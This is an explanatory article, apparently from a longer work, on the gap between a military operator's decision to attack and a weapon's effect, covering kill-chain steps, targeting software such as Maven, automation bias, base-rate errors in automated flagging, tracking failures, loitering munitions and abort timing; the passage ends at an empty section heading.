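# The distance between an operator's decision and a weapon's effect: software layers, automation bias and detachment in targeting

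## What separates a decision to attack from its effect?

Military targeting means choosing what to attack and matching a weapon or other response to it. A soldier with a rifle can do all of this alone. He sees an enemy, fires, and usually sees some of the result. Modern armed forces divide the same work among many people and a growing amount of software. Sensors detect an object, a classifier (a program that sorts data into categories) labels it, and tracking software follows it across a map. Another program may rank it against other candidates, and the weapon may steer itself for the last part of its flight. A person decides at some point in this sequence, but the weapon's effect can differ a good deal from what that person understood at the time.

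"Cognitive distance" is a working term for the gap between what an operator understands and intends when deciding to attack and what the weapon then does. It is not an established measure and has no unit. Lawyers, psychologists and engineers have studied parts of it, usually under other names, and their findings conflict. Many legal and ethical scholars expect operators to defer to their machines, but military personnel in recent experiments have often distrusted them.

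### The steps of an attack

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Airmen call the sequence the "kill chain". The wording goes back to General Ronald Fogleman, then the service's chief of staff, who predicted in 1996 that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The Air Force applies the sequence to targets that turn up too late for the day's plan. For attacks prepared in advance, staff do the same work over planning cycles of roughly three to four days.

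Suppose a radar aircraft picks up a vehicle on a road where intelligence staff expect mobile missile launchers. This is the find step, and it depends on commanders' earlier decisions about which areas the sensors watch and which kinds of target matter most. In the fix step, staff turn more sensors on the vehicle to identify it and locate it exactly. Identification has up to three levels: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of vehicle or aircraft it is; and, where possible, what its crew intend, which staff may have to infer from its path relative to their own forces.

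The system now holds a track, which is a record of one object's position, movement and presumed identity over time. Sensors have to keep that record continuous. If they lose the vehicle behind a hill and then detect one on the far side, staff may have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again, before they can treat it as the same vehicle.

Most of the deliberation happens in the target step, which can take longer than any other. Staff choose the effect they want (such as destroying the launcher or only blocking its road), match a weapon to it, estimate the likely harm to civilians and their property, check the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, and obtain approval. In the engage step, someone confirms that the target is hostile, the order goes to the weapon's operator, and the operator releases the weapon. This step also includes guidance. An unguided shell follows the path its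 gunner gave it, while a guided missile may fly to stored coordinates, follow a laser spot that a person holds on the target, or home in with its own sensor. Finally, staff assess the attack by using sensors to look at the site again and judging whether it had its intended effect or needs repeating.

"The decision to attack" covers several decisions, often made by different people. For an attack in the day's plan, the commander approves the mission and the authority to engage normally passes to the crew. For a target that appears after take-off, the crew may need clearance from a radar aircraft or a forward air controller, and certain sensitive targets need approval from above the commander of the joint force. Each of these people has part of the information, and they may have only minutes to decide, in which case staff carry out several steps at once. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that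 with less planning time, staff may give less thought to matters such as fuse settings and the direction of attack, and that the risk of failure, civilian harm and hitting friendly troops can rise.

### Which parts the machine does

The operator's role in such a system is what engineers call human supervisory control. A person gives a computer instructions from time to time and receives feedback, while the computer runs the task. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, cite missile systems such as Tomahawk and Patriot, whose operators plan and decide more than their predecessors did and control less by hand.

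*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. An older scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, used a single number from one to ten, with the machine doing more at each level. Rating the four functions separately can distinguish a system that finds targets by itself but leaves the firing to a person from one that fires by itself at whatever a person designates, which a single number cannot do. In an attack, acquiring information means finding and following an object, analysis means working out what it is, deciding means choosing the target and weapon, and acting means releasing and guiding the weapon. These categories fit only loosely, since a track already combines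 measurement with a guess at the object's identity.

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers information or recommendations, which a person may accept or reject. It automates much of the work of collecting and analysing data, and sometimes part of the decision, but it does not fire weapons. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through by the monitoring group Airwars, illustrates how many steps such software can handle. In the story, algorithms flag a disused community centre in satellite images, log a phone that enters the area, translate a text message sent from it, match the phone to a man, and score him seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy army. An analyst then has three minutes to review the evidence and pass the decision on. Airwars, which is critical of these systems, based the story on several technologies, so it illustrates how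 work can be divided between software and people but does not prove that any particular army works this way.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, so the machine performs all four functions. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the user activates the weapon with a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle, and a sensor reading that fits the profile triggers the attack. This does not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, along with some close-in defences against incoming missiles and certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area while they look for a target. It does not count a missile merely because it navigates by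 itself or locks on to a target that a person has already chosen.

Diplomats have argued over where the machine's part begins. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a working draft by the UN's group of government experts on these weapons, described them as able to "identify, select, and engage" a target without an operator's intervention. Reaching Critical Will reported that some delegations feared the word "identify" would narrow the category, presumably because it might exclude a weapon whose user had described the target in advance. The draft rules this out by keeping a weapon in the category even if a person set the parameters of its targets. According to a UN transcript, the group also worked on the understanding that a particular formation singled out by the attackers differs from a class of objects from which the system chooses. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal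 autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries agreed on a definition in September 2026, but no treaty contains it yet.

A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve every attack, and a human on the loop if a person supervises and can stop attacks that would otherwise proceed. The Patriot, an American ground-based air defence missile system, can operate either way. In its semi-automatic mode, it launches nothing until the operator consents. In its automatic mode, Cummings and colleagues write, it launches unless the operator vetoes the computer's choice within about 15 seconds.

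A weapon still counts as autonomous under the ICRC's definition if a human is "on the loop", meaning an operator supervises it and can intervene. The ICRC says that almost all autonomous weapons now in military use are supervised this way, and that forces generally use them against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present. Mines are the main exception. This may be changing. In August, Al-Monitor (2026) reported a Red Cross warning that forces were already using autonomous weapons in "broader environments", with more risk to civilians.

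### Five gaps

Cognitive distance has at least five components. The physical gap is how far away the target is. The temporal gap is the time between the decision and the effect. The causal gap is the number of steps, machines and other people between the two. The informational gap is the detail lost between the scene and the operator. Much of it is lost in abstraction layers, which are stages of software that replace detailed data with a symbol, a label, a score or a ranked list. The moral gap is the extent to which the operator does not see the victims as people. Writers on the subject often use the term detachment here, meaning reduced emotional or moral engagement with the people an action affects.

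Four operators show how these vary. The entries are rough and follow from how each weapon works.

| Gap | Rifleman | Drone crew watching live video | Air defence operator supervising automatic fire | Soldier launching a loitering munition that picks its own target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Within sight | Up to thousands of kilometres | Often tens of kilometres | Usually out of sight |
| Temporal | A second or so | Seconds, after perhaps hours of watching | Seconds to veto, then the missile's flight | Unknown at launch |
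| Causal | Trigger and bullet | Video link, other crew, approving officers, guided missile | Radar, identification software, launch logic, missile | Onboard sensor and target profile |
| Informational | Own eyes, often a poor view | Long but narrow view through a camera | Symbol, speed, height and heading | Type of target, but not which one, where or when |
| Moral | May see a face | May see people before and after the strike | Sees no people, though an aircraft may carry them | May never see anyone |

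The drone crew is the most distant of the four, yet it may watch a man for hours and then see the strike, while the rifleman may fire at a muzzle flash in a hedge and never learn who was behind it. Distance also doesn't determine how many people the decision passes through. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that a remotely operated drone can leave targeting and the use of force entirely to a human operator. The U.S. Air Force notes that when an armed drone detects the target itself, its crew may find and fix the target almost at once and may then attack without a lengthy approval process.

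For the air defence operator, the moral gap depends on what the symbol represents. A missile has nobody aboard, so its symbol hides no victim, but an aircraft carrying a crew or passengers can produce a similar symbol. The temporal gap is also ambiguous, because it is not obvious whether the decision to fire was the operator's failure to veto, which takes effect in seconds, or the order to switch the system to automatic, which someone else may have given hours earlier.

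A soldier using a loitering munition that selects its own targets may be much closer to the target than a drone crew and still know far less about it. The ICRC says the user of any autonomous weapon "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)", or the exact time or place of the strike. Other loitering munitions send back video and wait for approval, so the soldier's knowledge of the target is closer to the drone crew's.

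The delay between a decision and its effect can be long even when the mechanism connecting them is simple. A mine may explode years after someone lays it, and the victim may be someone who was not yet born when the war ended. The definitions leave open the empirical question of whether any one of these gaps causes another, and in particular whether physical distance produces moral distance.

### Names for misplaced reliance

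An operator who receives a machine's advice can rely on it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to use automated output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use the term more broadly for any over-reliance on an automated system, and describe two kinds of error it causes. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when an officer approves a strike on a lorry because the software has labelled it a missile launcher. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no alert, as when an operator overlooks an approaching aircraft that the system has not flagged.

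Complacency is insufficient monitoring of automation that usually works, and overtrust is trusting a system more than its reliability warrants. The first is a behavior and the second an attitude, and one can occur without the other. For example, an operator with 15 seconds to veto a launch may rely on the computer without trusting it much, because there is no time to do anything else.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject algorithmic advice even when it is at least as good as the alternative. In older terms that engineers still use, Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". An observer cannot diagnose either from behaviour alone, because an officer may accept every recommendation after checking each one and finding it sound, or may reject most of them because the algorithm is bad. To make the diagnosis, a researcher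 has to know how often the system is right and how well the officer would have done without it.

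## How do layers of software change what the operator sees and decides?

An officer who approves a strike from a headquarters usually works from a box, a label, a symbol on a map and a line in a list, which several programs have produced from the original photograph or radio signal. The Maven Smart System, the U.S. military's main targeting software, does much of this processing. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, it gathers intelligence data, displays what AI models find in them on a single map, and lets a user go from a detected target to a strike order without changing programs. In 2024, the version at U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

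### From photograph to approval screen

Suppose an enemy crew has parked a radar lorry under trees beside a barn. The example and its numbers are invented, but the steps are typical of targeting software.

A satellite photographs the farm. The photograph doesn't show what the branches cover or what happened before or after it was taken. Intelligence staff chose where to point the satellite, so a second lorry in the next valley may never enter the system.

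A computer-vision program trained on labelled pictures then searches the photograph for patches that resemble military objects. It gives each patch a score and passes on those above a threshold. The rest may stay in storage, but nothing prompts an analyst to look at them. A lower threshold catches more lorries but also flags more barns by mistake. Developers typically choose a starting threshold by testing the program on pictures whose contents they know, and the customer or the unit may adjust it later.

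The program also has to name what it has found. Suppose it scores this patch 0.62 for a mobile radar, 0.30 for a fuel tanker and 0.08 for a crane. Maven draws a yellow box around such a detection and labels it. If the screen shows only "mobile radar", the analyst doesn't see the other two possibilities. If the screen also shows the 0.62, the analyst can read it as a 62% chance of a radar only if someone has checked that about 62% of detections with that score are correct in similar weather and terrain. The program can also choose only among the categories its developers gave it, so it may label an unfamiliar farm machine as the military vehicle it most resembles. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) recounts that soldiers using Maven saw an algorithm get worse as the weather changed and had to work with its developers to improve it.

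Next, the software combines the detection with other records, which engineers call fusion. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) explains why armies need it. Satellite pictures arrive late, so intercepted transmissions are often the quicker way to find something that moves. But direction-finding equipment becomes less accurate at long range, and an enemy can send out false radar signals, so staff also want imagery unless the target is somewhere remote and unpopulated. The symbol for the lorry might combine a photograph taken three hours ago with a signal picked up two minutes ago, whose source could be anywhere within a kilometre, but the map shows a single point. Engineers decided how close two records must be in place and time before the software treats them as one object, and an officer looking at the point can't see that rule.

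Fusion can also make one fact look like several pieces of evidence. In the fictional case from Airwars, a man's score draws on his social media connections, his phone calls to members of the enemy army and his trips past one of its bases. A man whose brother served at that base might have all three for the same innocent reason.

An analyst or a program can now nominate the lorry as a target. In NATO practice, a staff board manages the list of targets most worth attacking, and commanders set the priorities. The entry on the list may hold little more than a category, a position and a priority. The analyst's suspicion that the vehicle is a fuel tanker may stay in a file that nobody further up the chain of command opens.

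The software may then rank the targets and the weapons available for each. Maven's recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft and other assets for a strike, and public demonstrations show a user comparing them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A ranking combines different measures into one order, and the user may not see how much each one counts. The order also doesn't show whether the top two options are almost equal or far apart. If the designers left blast radius out of the comparison, the list will not show that the aircraft in second place carries a smaller bomb.

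Finally, an officer sees the symbol, the label, the recommended weapon and a way to approve the strike. The officer's ability to trace the evidence back depends on the software's design and on access rights. Maven changes its interface and restricts data by role and clearance, so the person approving may not see everything the analyst saw. Eli Talbert, a U.S. Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, approval becomes the default. He offers this as a judgement about design, not an experimental result.

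By this stage intelligence staff, developers, engineers and commanders have all set thresholds that affected the lorry, some of them months earlier, and the approving officer may have set none. Outsiders can't tell where Maven's thresholds lie. Probasco leaves out the details of the system because American forces still use it. In Britain, which is building a targeting network, Tollast and colleagues found that one of the official design principles was "automation by default, human by exception", and that practitioners often lacked a common understanding of how their roles would change.

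### What a label hides

The lorry's label could mislead because the photograph was poor, but if the object the software is meant to detect is rare, a label can also mislead when the software works as its makers promised.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army uses software to screen 10,000 people, 200 of whom are combatants. The software flags 90% of the combatants (180 people) and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800 (490 people). Only 180 of the 670 people flagged, or about 27%, are combatants.

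In general, if *b* is the share of combatants in the population, *d* the share of combatants whom the software detects and *f* the share of other people whom it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are right = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Here *b* is 0.02, so even a small *f* applies to 9,800 innocent people. The software classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 people correctly, so its developer could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy even though nearly three in four flags are wrong. If the army used the same software on a group of 10,000 in which half were combatants, it would produce 4,500 true flags and 250 false ones, and about 95% of flags would be right.

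The word "combatant" would look the same on the screen in both places. To judge how likely the label is to be correct, an operator would need all three numbers in the formula, and the label includes none of them. The operator may not learn them from experience either. An operator who reviews only flagged people never sees the 20 combatants the software missed or the 9,310 other people it correctly left unflagged, and may never find out which flags were false. Each false flag also comes with the evidence that triggered it, so individual cases can look convincing.

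A second source of evidence helps only if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose the army acts only when a second check, with the same error rates, agrees with the first. If the two err independently, 162 true flags and about 25 false ones remain, so 87% of the remaining flags are correct. If both draw on the same phone records, the second may repeat the first one's mistakes and leave the share of correct flags near 27%. An operator whose screen shows only "two sources" could not tell which case applies.

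### Options that never reach the screen

Talbert distinguishes automation bias from what he calls the triage trap, though the two look much the same from outside. With automation bias, the officer can still see the alternatives, but in the triage trap the software has already removed the other plausible targets, and the officer can only approve or reject what remains.

In the case of the lorry, one screen might recommend "mobile radar" and list "fuel tanker" below it as less likely. An officer who ignores the tanker has relied too heavily on the recommendation. If another screen showed only "mobile radar", an officer could make the same mistake without ignoring anything. Teaching officers to doubt recommendations might help with the first screen, but the second requires a change to what the software displays. An experiment could distinguish the two failures by giving one group the full list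 and another the shortened one. If people chose well from the full list and badly from the shortened one, the filtering would be the cause.

Talbert's evidence is an anecdote from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI system was searching hotel camera feeds for a member of the opposing team, who left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The system moved that camera's feed down its list, below others where it had more confident matches. After another sensor suggested that the person had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the person's uneven walk. The analyst could catch the error only because the other sensor conflicted with the system's ranking and the team still had the original video.

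Staffs have always filtered what commanders see. No general reads every report, and Talbert says the problem is old. But a commander can ask a staff officer what he left out and why. A threshold applies the same cut to every image in every unit that uses the software, so a bad setting causes the same omission everywhere. However, engineers can test a threshold in advance and correct it everywhere at once, which is an advantage over relying on a tired analyst.

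### Why armies want the layers

Without software, much of the data would go unseen. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States had more drone cameras recording than analysts to watch them, and some footage was never reviewed. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's imagery. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has said that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. His figures are a recollection, and he has an interest in the project's reputation, but the shortage of analysts is not in doubt.

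Manual work loses information too. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how American staffs have built the target list for air campaigns out of spreadsheets and slides. Different commands hold different versions, which staff struggle to keep up to date, and confusing them can lead to harm to civilians or friendly troops. A shared database would reduce that risk, but any error in it would reach everyone at once.

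Some abstraction also shows people things they could never see for themselves. Radio transmissions are invisible, and operators need a display to use ground surveillance radar, which can detect people walking dozens of kilometres away. Software that compares thousands of detections over several weeks may reveal a pattern that no analyst had time to find.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, puts this in a longer history. Bombardiers in the Second World War used a mechanical sight to calculate when to release their bombs. By the late 1990s, an operator could enter coordinates and leave the rest to a satellite-guided kit on the bomb. Complex military systems have increasingly shielded people from large amounts of data, partly by design. Kahn regards the lighter mental load as a benefit but warns that it can also lead people to hand over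 judgements they ought to keep.

### Distance and engagement at the interface

How much a simplified picture helps depends on how well it fits the decision. Edwin Hutchins, James Hollan and Donald Norman proposed a theory of this in 1986, and Ballas, Heitmeyer and Pérez described and tested it in *Evaluating Two Aspects of Direct Manipulation in Advanced Cockpits* (1992). The theory concerns "direct manipulation", in which users act on a picture of the things they are working with, for example by dragging a file to a folder, instead of typing commands to a computer that acts as a go-between.

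In this theory, distance is the mental work of translating what a user intends into what the machine offers, and of interpreting what comes back. One part is semantic distance, which a user faces when, for example, they want to delete every file whose name ends in "text" and the computer has no single command for that. Another is articulatory distance, which lies in the form of the command. The Unix command to display a file, for example, is "cat", which gives no hint of its meaning. Direct engagement is the involvement that comes from acting on the objects themselves. For this, users must be able to use what the computer displays as part of their next instruction, such as by tapping a filename in a list instead of retyping it.

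This distance is between a person and an interface, whereas cognitive distance in targeting extends to the weapon's effect. An interface can shorten the first without shortening the second. For example, touching a clear red symbol on a map may feel direct even when the object it represents is a tractor.

Ballas and colleagues at the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory studied how quickly people could resume a task that a machine had been doing for them. Twenty members of the laboratory's staff used a joystick to keep a gunsight on an enemy aircraft while judging, on another part of the screen, whether approaching contacts were hostile. The computer took over the judging whenever the gunsight task became harder and handed it back when that task became easier.

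Each contact started black and then changed colour. Blue meant the system had designated the contact neutral, and red meant hostile. In both cases the participant only had to confirm the designation. Amber meant unknown, and the participant had to classify the contact by a rule. For example, an aeroplane at a speed of 800 was hostile and one at 300 was neutral, while a fighter was hostile if its bearing stayed constant.

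Five people used each of four interfaces. One showed moving symbols on a radar-like map, and participants answered by touching the screen. Another showed a table of contacts and their data, and participants typed their answers on a keypad. The third combined the map with the keypad, and the fourth combined the table with the touchscreen. The map represented low semantic distance, and the touchscreen represented direct engagement.

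The researchers compared response times on the first and seventh decisions after the handover. People using the map and touchscreen were as fast on the first as on the seventh. Those using either of the mixed interfaces started slowly and then improved, and those using the table and keypad were slow both times. The difference between interfaces was statistically significant among 12 participants retested four months later, and the results from the original 20 were similar. The advantage appeared only when people had to take over quickly, and over all the decisions together the four interfaces did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy.

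The table, which was the simpler display, also suited the simpler decision. The delay after the handover was greater with the table when participants had to classify a contact, but greater with the map when they only had to confirm a colour. One drawback of the touchscreen was that its users aimed the gunsight less accurately just after the handover, presumably because pointing interfered with steering.

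Participants with the map felt more aware of the situation when they took over. They noticed that activity increased just before each handover. Participants with the table didn't notice this, although the same events appeared on their screens. The designers had left the contacts' positions out of the table because the task didn't require them. This is a small example of how leaving out seemingly irrelevant data can unintentionally make users less aware of what is happening.

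The experiment was small, and only two participants were licensed pilots. It also provides little evidence about mistaken labels. Participants had to choose "hostile" to "confirm" a red contact, so their 95% accuracy on such decisions shows only that they could match colours. They were 78% accurate on the contacts they had to judge for themselves.

### Twenty people and two thousand

Maven's map resembles the better display in that experiment, since users select targets directly on it, but Maven does much more with their choices. Once a person approves a target, it automatically sends the target data and fire orders to an artillery unit. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six functions that define such systems: taking in data, generating insights from it, letting users build their own displays, automating the steps that carry out a decision, sharing information, and connecting to other military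 software. Maven also now includes large language models, which answer analysts' questions in ordinary English and can propose courses of action. An analyst who relies on such an answer is reading a summary of labels that other software produced.

American forces have used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran. The best-known claim about it is that it lets about 20 people do the work of 2,000. This comes from Emelia Probasco's 2024 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She wrote that the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps had matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell with roughly 20 people in its own cell. The earlier cell had the benefit of more than 2,000 staff. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise, but she cites no source for the comparison.

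The paper compares performance in exercises with performance in a war. The corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practise finding, identifying and striking targets, first in simulation and eventually with live fire at practice targets. The paper does not define "performance", so a reader can't tell whether the cells were equally fast, equally accurate or both. In later accounts, CSIS dates the result to the 2023 and 2024 exercises, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date it to 2022.

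The two headcounts may not cover the same jobs either. The 2003 figure counts staff from whom the cell "benefitted", which might include people who collected and processed intelligence for it, while the corps's figure counts only people in the cell. At least 21 companies helped to develop Maven, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises. If the 20 exclude those engineers and everyone who runs the sensors, part of the saving comes from how the people were counted. The software plausibly still saved a great deal of labour, since much of the old work was copying data from one system to another, but the claim is not evidence that 20 people check targets as well as 2,000 did.

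Army leaders say they want to reach 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. A single commander would have 3.6 seconds for each decision. If 20 people split the work, each deciding alone and doing nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. MeriTalk (2024) quotes General John Cogbill of the 18th Airborne Corps as saying that the original exercise used AI to identify potential targets and then passed them digitally "to a shooter". C4ISRNET reports his claim that this transfer now takes under a minute. That figure measures how fast the information moves and doesn't show how long anyone spends checking whether the AI identified the target correctly.

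The soldiers in Probasco's account were not especially deferential to AI. Many at first doubted that it was useful for artillery, and even after they accepted it, operators switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. Falling accuracy is easier to notice in an exercise, where the organisers know what the practice targets are, than in a war, where it may take days to find out what a strike hit.

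## What does automated target tracking change about the decision to fire?

A lorry can drive away after an officer has approved an attack on it, so gunners used to keep a sight on the target until the shot landed. Many weapons now use a tracker, software that follows an object from one sensor reading to the next. How much of the decision passes to the software depends on when the person stops watching and whether they chose a particular object or only a type of object.

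### How a tracker follows an object

A radar detects a lorry at intervals, perhaps once a second, and the detections don't show whether they came from the same vehicle. A tracker links them by repeating three steps. First, it predicts where each object it is following should be by now, usually from the object's last position and speed. It then matches the new detections to existing tracks by how well they fit the predictions. Finally, it updates each track to a position between the prediction and the measurement, closer to whichever is likely to be more accurate. If the lorry was heading east at 15 metres a second, the software predicts that it will be about 15 metres further east a second later. A detection close to that point is added to the lorry's track, while one 200 metres away probably starts a new track.

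Similarly, once the pilot of a camera-guided drone has marked an object, the software searches each new frame for the patch that most resembles it.

One typical tracking error is to treat a vehicle as new after it has been hidden from view. If the lorry passes under a bridge, the detections stop and the software can only predict its position. The estimate gets worse with every second, and after enough missed detections the software drops the track. When the lorry comes out on the far side, it may receive a new track number and an empty history. If an analyst had noted on the first track that the lorry stopped to unload bread at a village shop, people looking at the second track may not see the note.

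Two vehicles that meet at a junction can swap identities. If a missile launcher and a fuel tanker arrive together and leave by different roads, the software may match them the wrong way round, and the tanker then carries the launcher's label. Both tracks look unbroken on the map, so nothing prompts an operator to check them. (Confusion over a track number also played a part when the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.)

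A target's label can stay on the screen after the evidence for it is out of date. For example, an analyst might mark a lorry as hostile at noon because it is transmitting on a military frequency. At one o'clock the evidence for that label is an hour old, but the operator sees it combined in a single symbol with a position updated a second ago. Better tracking can make the age of the evidence harder to notice, because a symbol that follows the lorry smoothly looks entirely up to date.

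*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War, describes a possible tracking error in combat. Footage published in January 2024 showed a Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition, lock on to an armoured vehicle, turn aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The software may have lost the vehicle and locked on to something that resembled it, though a steering fault could look much the same on video.

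### From steering to activation

A pilot who steers a drone by hand until it hits keeps deciding throughout the flight, since not turning away is in effect a decision to go on. If people climb out of a targeted lorry during the approach, the pilot may see them and can still turn the drone away. Pilots can keep this control even at long range. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes a heavy attack drone called the Zozulia, which operators can control over satellite internet from anywhere in Ukraine.

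With lock-on, the pilot marks a lorry and the software keeps the drone pointed at it while the pilot watches. The pilot has made one decision about one object and can still reverse it, but the work has changed from steering to supervising. This may free the pilot to look more carefully at the target, but it may also make the pilot complacent, because the steering that used to demand attention is going well without them.

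Automated guidance over the last stretch begins in the same way, but the drone can complete the attack without its pilot. The Kyiv Independent explains that pilots select an object on the screen while they still have video, and the drone keeps heading for it after interference breaks the connection. Enemy jamming may therefore determine when the pilot can no longer change the choice of target. Because a person picked the target, the drone falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

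When a loitering munition chooses its own target within an area, the user makes a different kind of decision. By activating the weapon, the user in effect authorises it to attack anything that fits a certain description, in a certain place, for a certain time. The ICRC warns that users neither choose nor know the exact target, time or place. Neil Davison, a policy adviser at the organisation, explains in the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the vehicle or the victim, rather than the user, triggers the strike. The user will therefore have attacked a farmer without ever having considered him if the only lorry that fits the profile is his.

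For this reason the ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation, the last point at which a person can judge whether it is lawful. Others disagree about when an attack begins. If the ICRC is right, the user must consider in advance everything that might trigger the weapon. How hard that is depends on the target. In the ICRC's examples, a merchant ship is unlikely to match the profile of an enemy submarine, but a weapon used against utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

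Activating a weapon can therefore come close to choosing a target. If a user has good reason to believe that one enemy warship is the only vessel in an area, "any warship here" and "that warship" refer to the same thing. On a busy road, "any vehicle of this type" could refer to several vehicles, including ones the user doesn't know about. Verdict quotes a report on autonomous weapons that warned of "more distance in time, space and understanding" between decisions to use force and their consequences. Cognitive distance means nearly the same thing here, and the busier the area, the less the user understands about what the weapon will strike.

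### How quickly information ages

People walk at about 1.4 metres a second. Someone whom a sensor saw at a known spot can be 42 metres away after 30 seconds and 840 metres away after 10 minutes. If nobody knows which way the person went, the area to consider is a circle:

area = π × (speed × time)²

After 30 seconds the circle covers about 5,500 square metres, less than a football pitch. After 10 minutes it covers about 2.2 square kilometres. A delay 20 times as long makes the area 400 times as large, because the area grows with the square of the time.

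These figures are upper limits, since people stop, turn back and walk around buildings. The same distances apply to people walking towards the target, so anyone who was within 840 metres of it when the operator last looked could be standing beside it 10 minutes later. In a town with 1,000 people per square kilometre, that is about 2,200 people, compared with five or six after 30 seconds.

A tracker that keeps its lock lets the weapon follow a moving target. It doesn't detect bystanders who walk into the blast area unless its designers have also made it look for them. It also doesn't reassess the reason for the attack, so even a tracker that works perfectly will follow a soldier who has surrendered as closely as one who is still fighting. The ICRC points out that a person can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, for example by surrendering or being wounded, and that a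 soldier laying down a rifle may look much the same in sensor data as one about to raise it.

The time since a person last judged the scene therefore matters as well as the time since a sensor last measured it. When a pilot steers by hand, the last human judgement is as old as the video delay. If a drone flying at 25 metres a second loses its link 400 metres from the target, that judgement is 16 seconds old at impact, and a pedestrian can cover 22 metres in that time. When a loitering munition selects its own target without anyone watching, the last human judgement dates from its activation, though its sensors may have measured the target a fraction of a second before the strike.

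The age of targeting information matters less for some targets than for others. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones smuggled close to them in lorries. According to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, Ukraine claimed that drones which lost their signal used AI to find and strike their targets. If so, the absence of a pilot in the last seconds probably changed little about the attackers' decision, because a parked bomber does not move or stop being a military target in that time.

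### When an abort can help

An abort function lets the operator cancel or divert an attack that is already under way, so something the operator learns after the decision to fire can still affect the result. This works only if the time left before impact is longer than the total time it takes for the video to reach the operator, the operator to recognise the problem, the command to reach the weapon, and the weapon to turn away from anyone it might hurt.

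Signal delay can leave an operator too little time to abort a strike. Suppose a child runs into view four seconds before impact. If the signal takes one second in each direction, the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react and the weapon takes one second to get clear, the abort takes 4.5 seconds and fails. Over a local link that takes 0.1 seconds in each direction, the abort takes 2.7 seconds and the child may live. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (Enemark, 2025) raises this problem for drones whose operators are on another continent, where satellite links can add a few seconds. A supervisor in a nearby aircraft would have a faster link, but Enemark also cites doubts that a fighter pilot in action would have time to manage drones.

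An abort also requires a working link. This is a particular problem for automated guidance over the last stretch, because jamming that stops the pilot from steering usually stops the pilot from aborting too. Someone has to decide beforehand whether a drone that loses contact should carry on or give up. Carrying on preserves the attack on a correctly identified target, but giving up may save people if the pilot made a mistake.

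A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable avoids the choice, since it has no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that such drones now make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable lets the pilot keep seeing through the drone's camera and steering it, so Ukraine has not responded to jamming only by moving towards autonomy.

Even with a good link, the power to abort a strike is a weaker safeguard than a requirement to approve it, because a strike that needs no approval goes ahead if the operator is distracted. Armies want automation partly so that each operator can supervise more weapons, which makes the problem worse. Someone supervising a dozen loitering munitions could perhaps recall all of them with one command, but to stop one bad strike they would have to notice in time which munition had begun an attack, and on what.

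The ICRC (2019) called supervision and the ability to deactivate a weapon "absolute minimum requirements" and added that "even that is no panacea". Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that designers may have to slow autonomous systems to human speed, and that earlier human decisions cannot replace control during use. Where nobody can watch the weapon, the ICRC wants it to destroy or disable itself. A time limit of this kind cannot save the child in the example, but it limits how old the user's information can become.

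### Automated guidance in Ukraine

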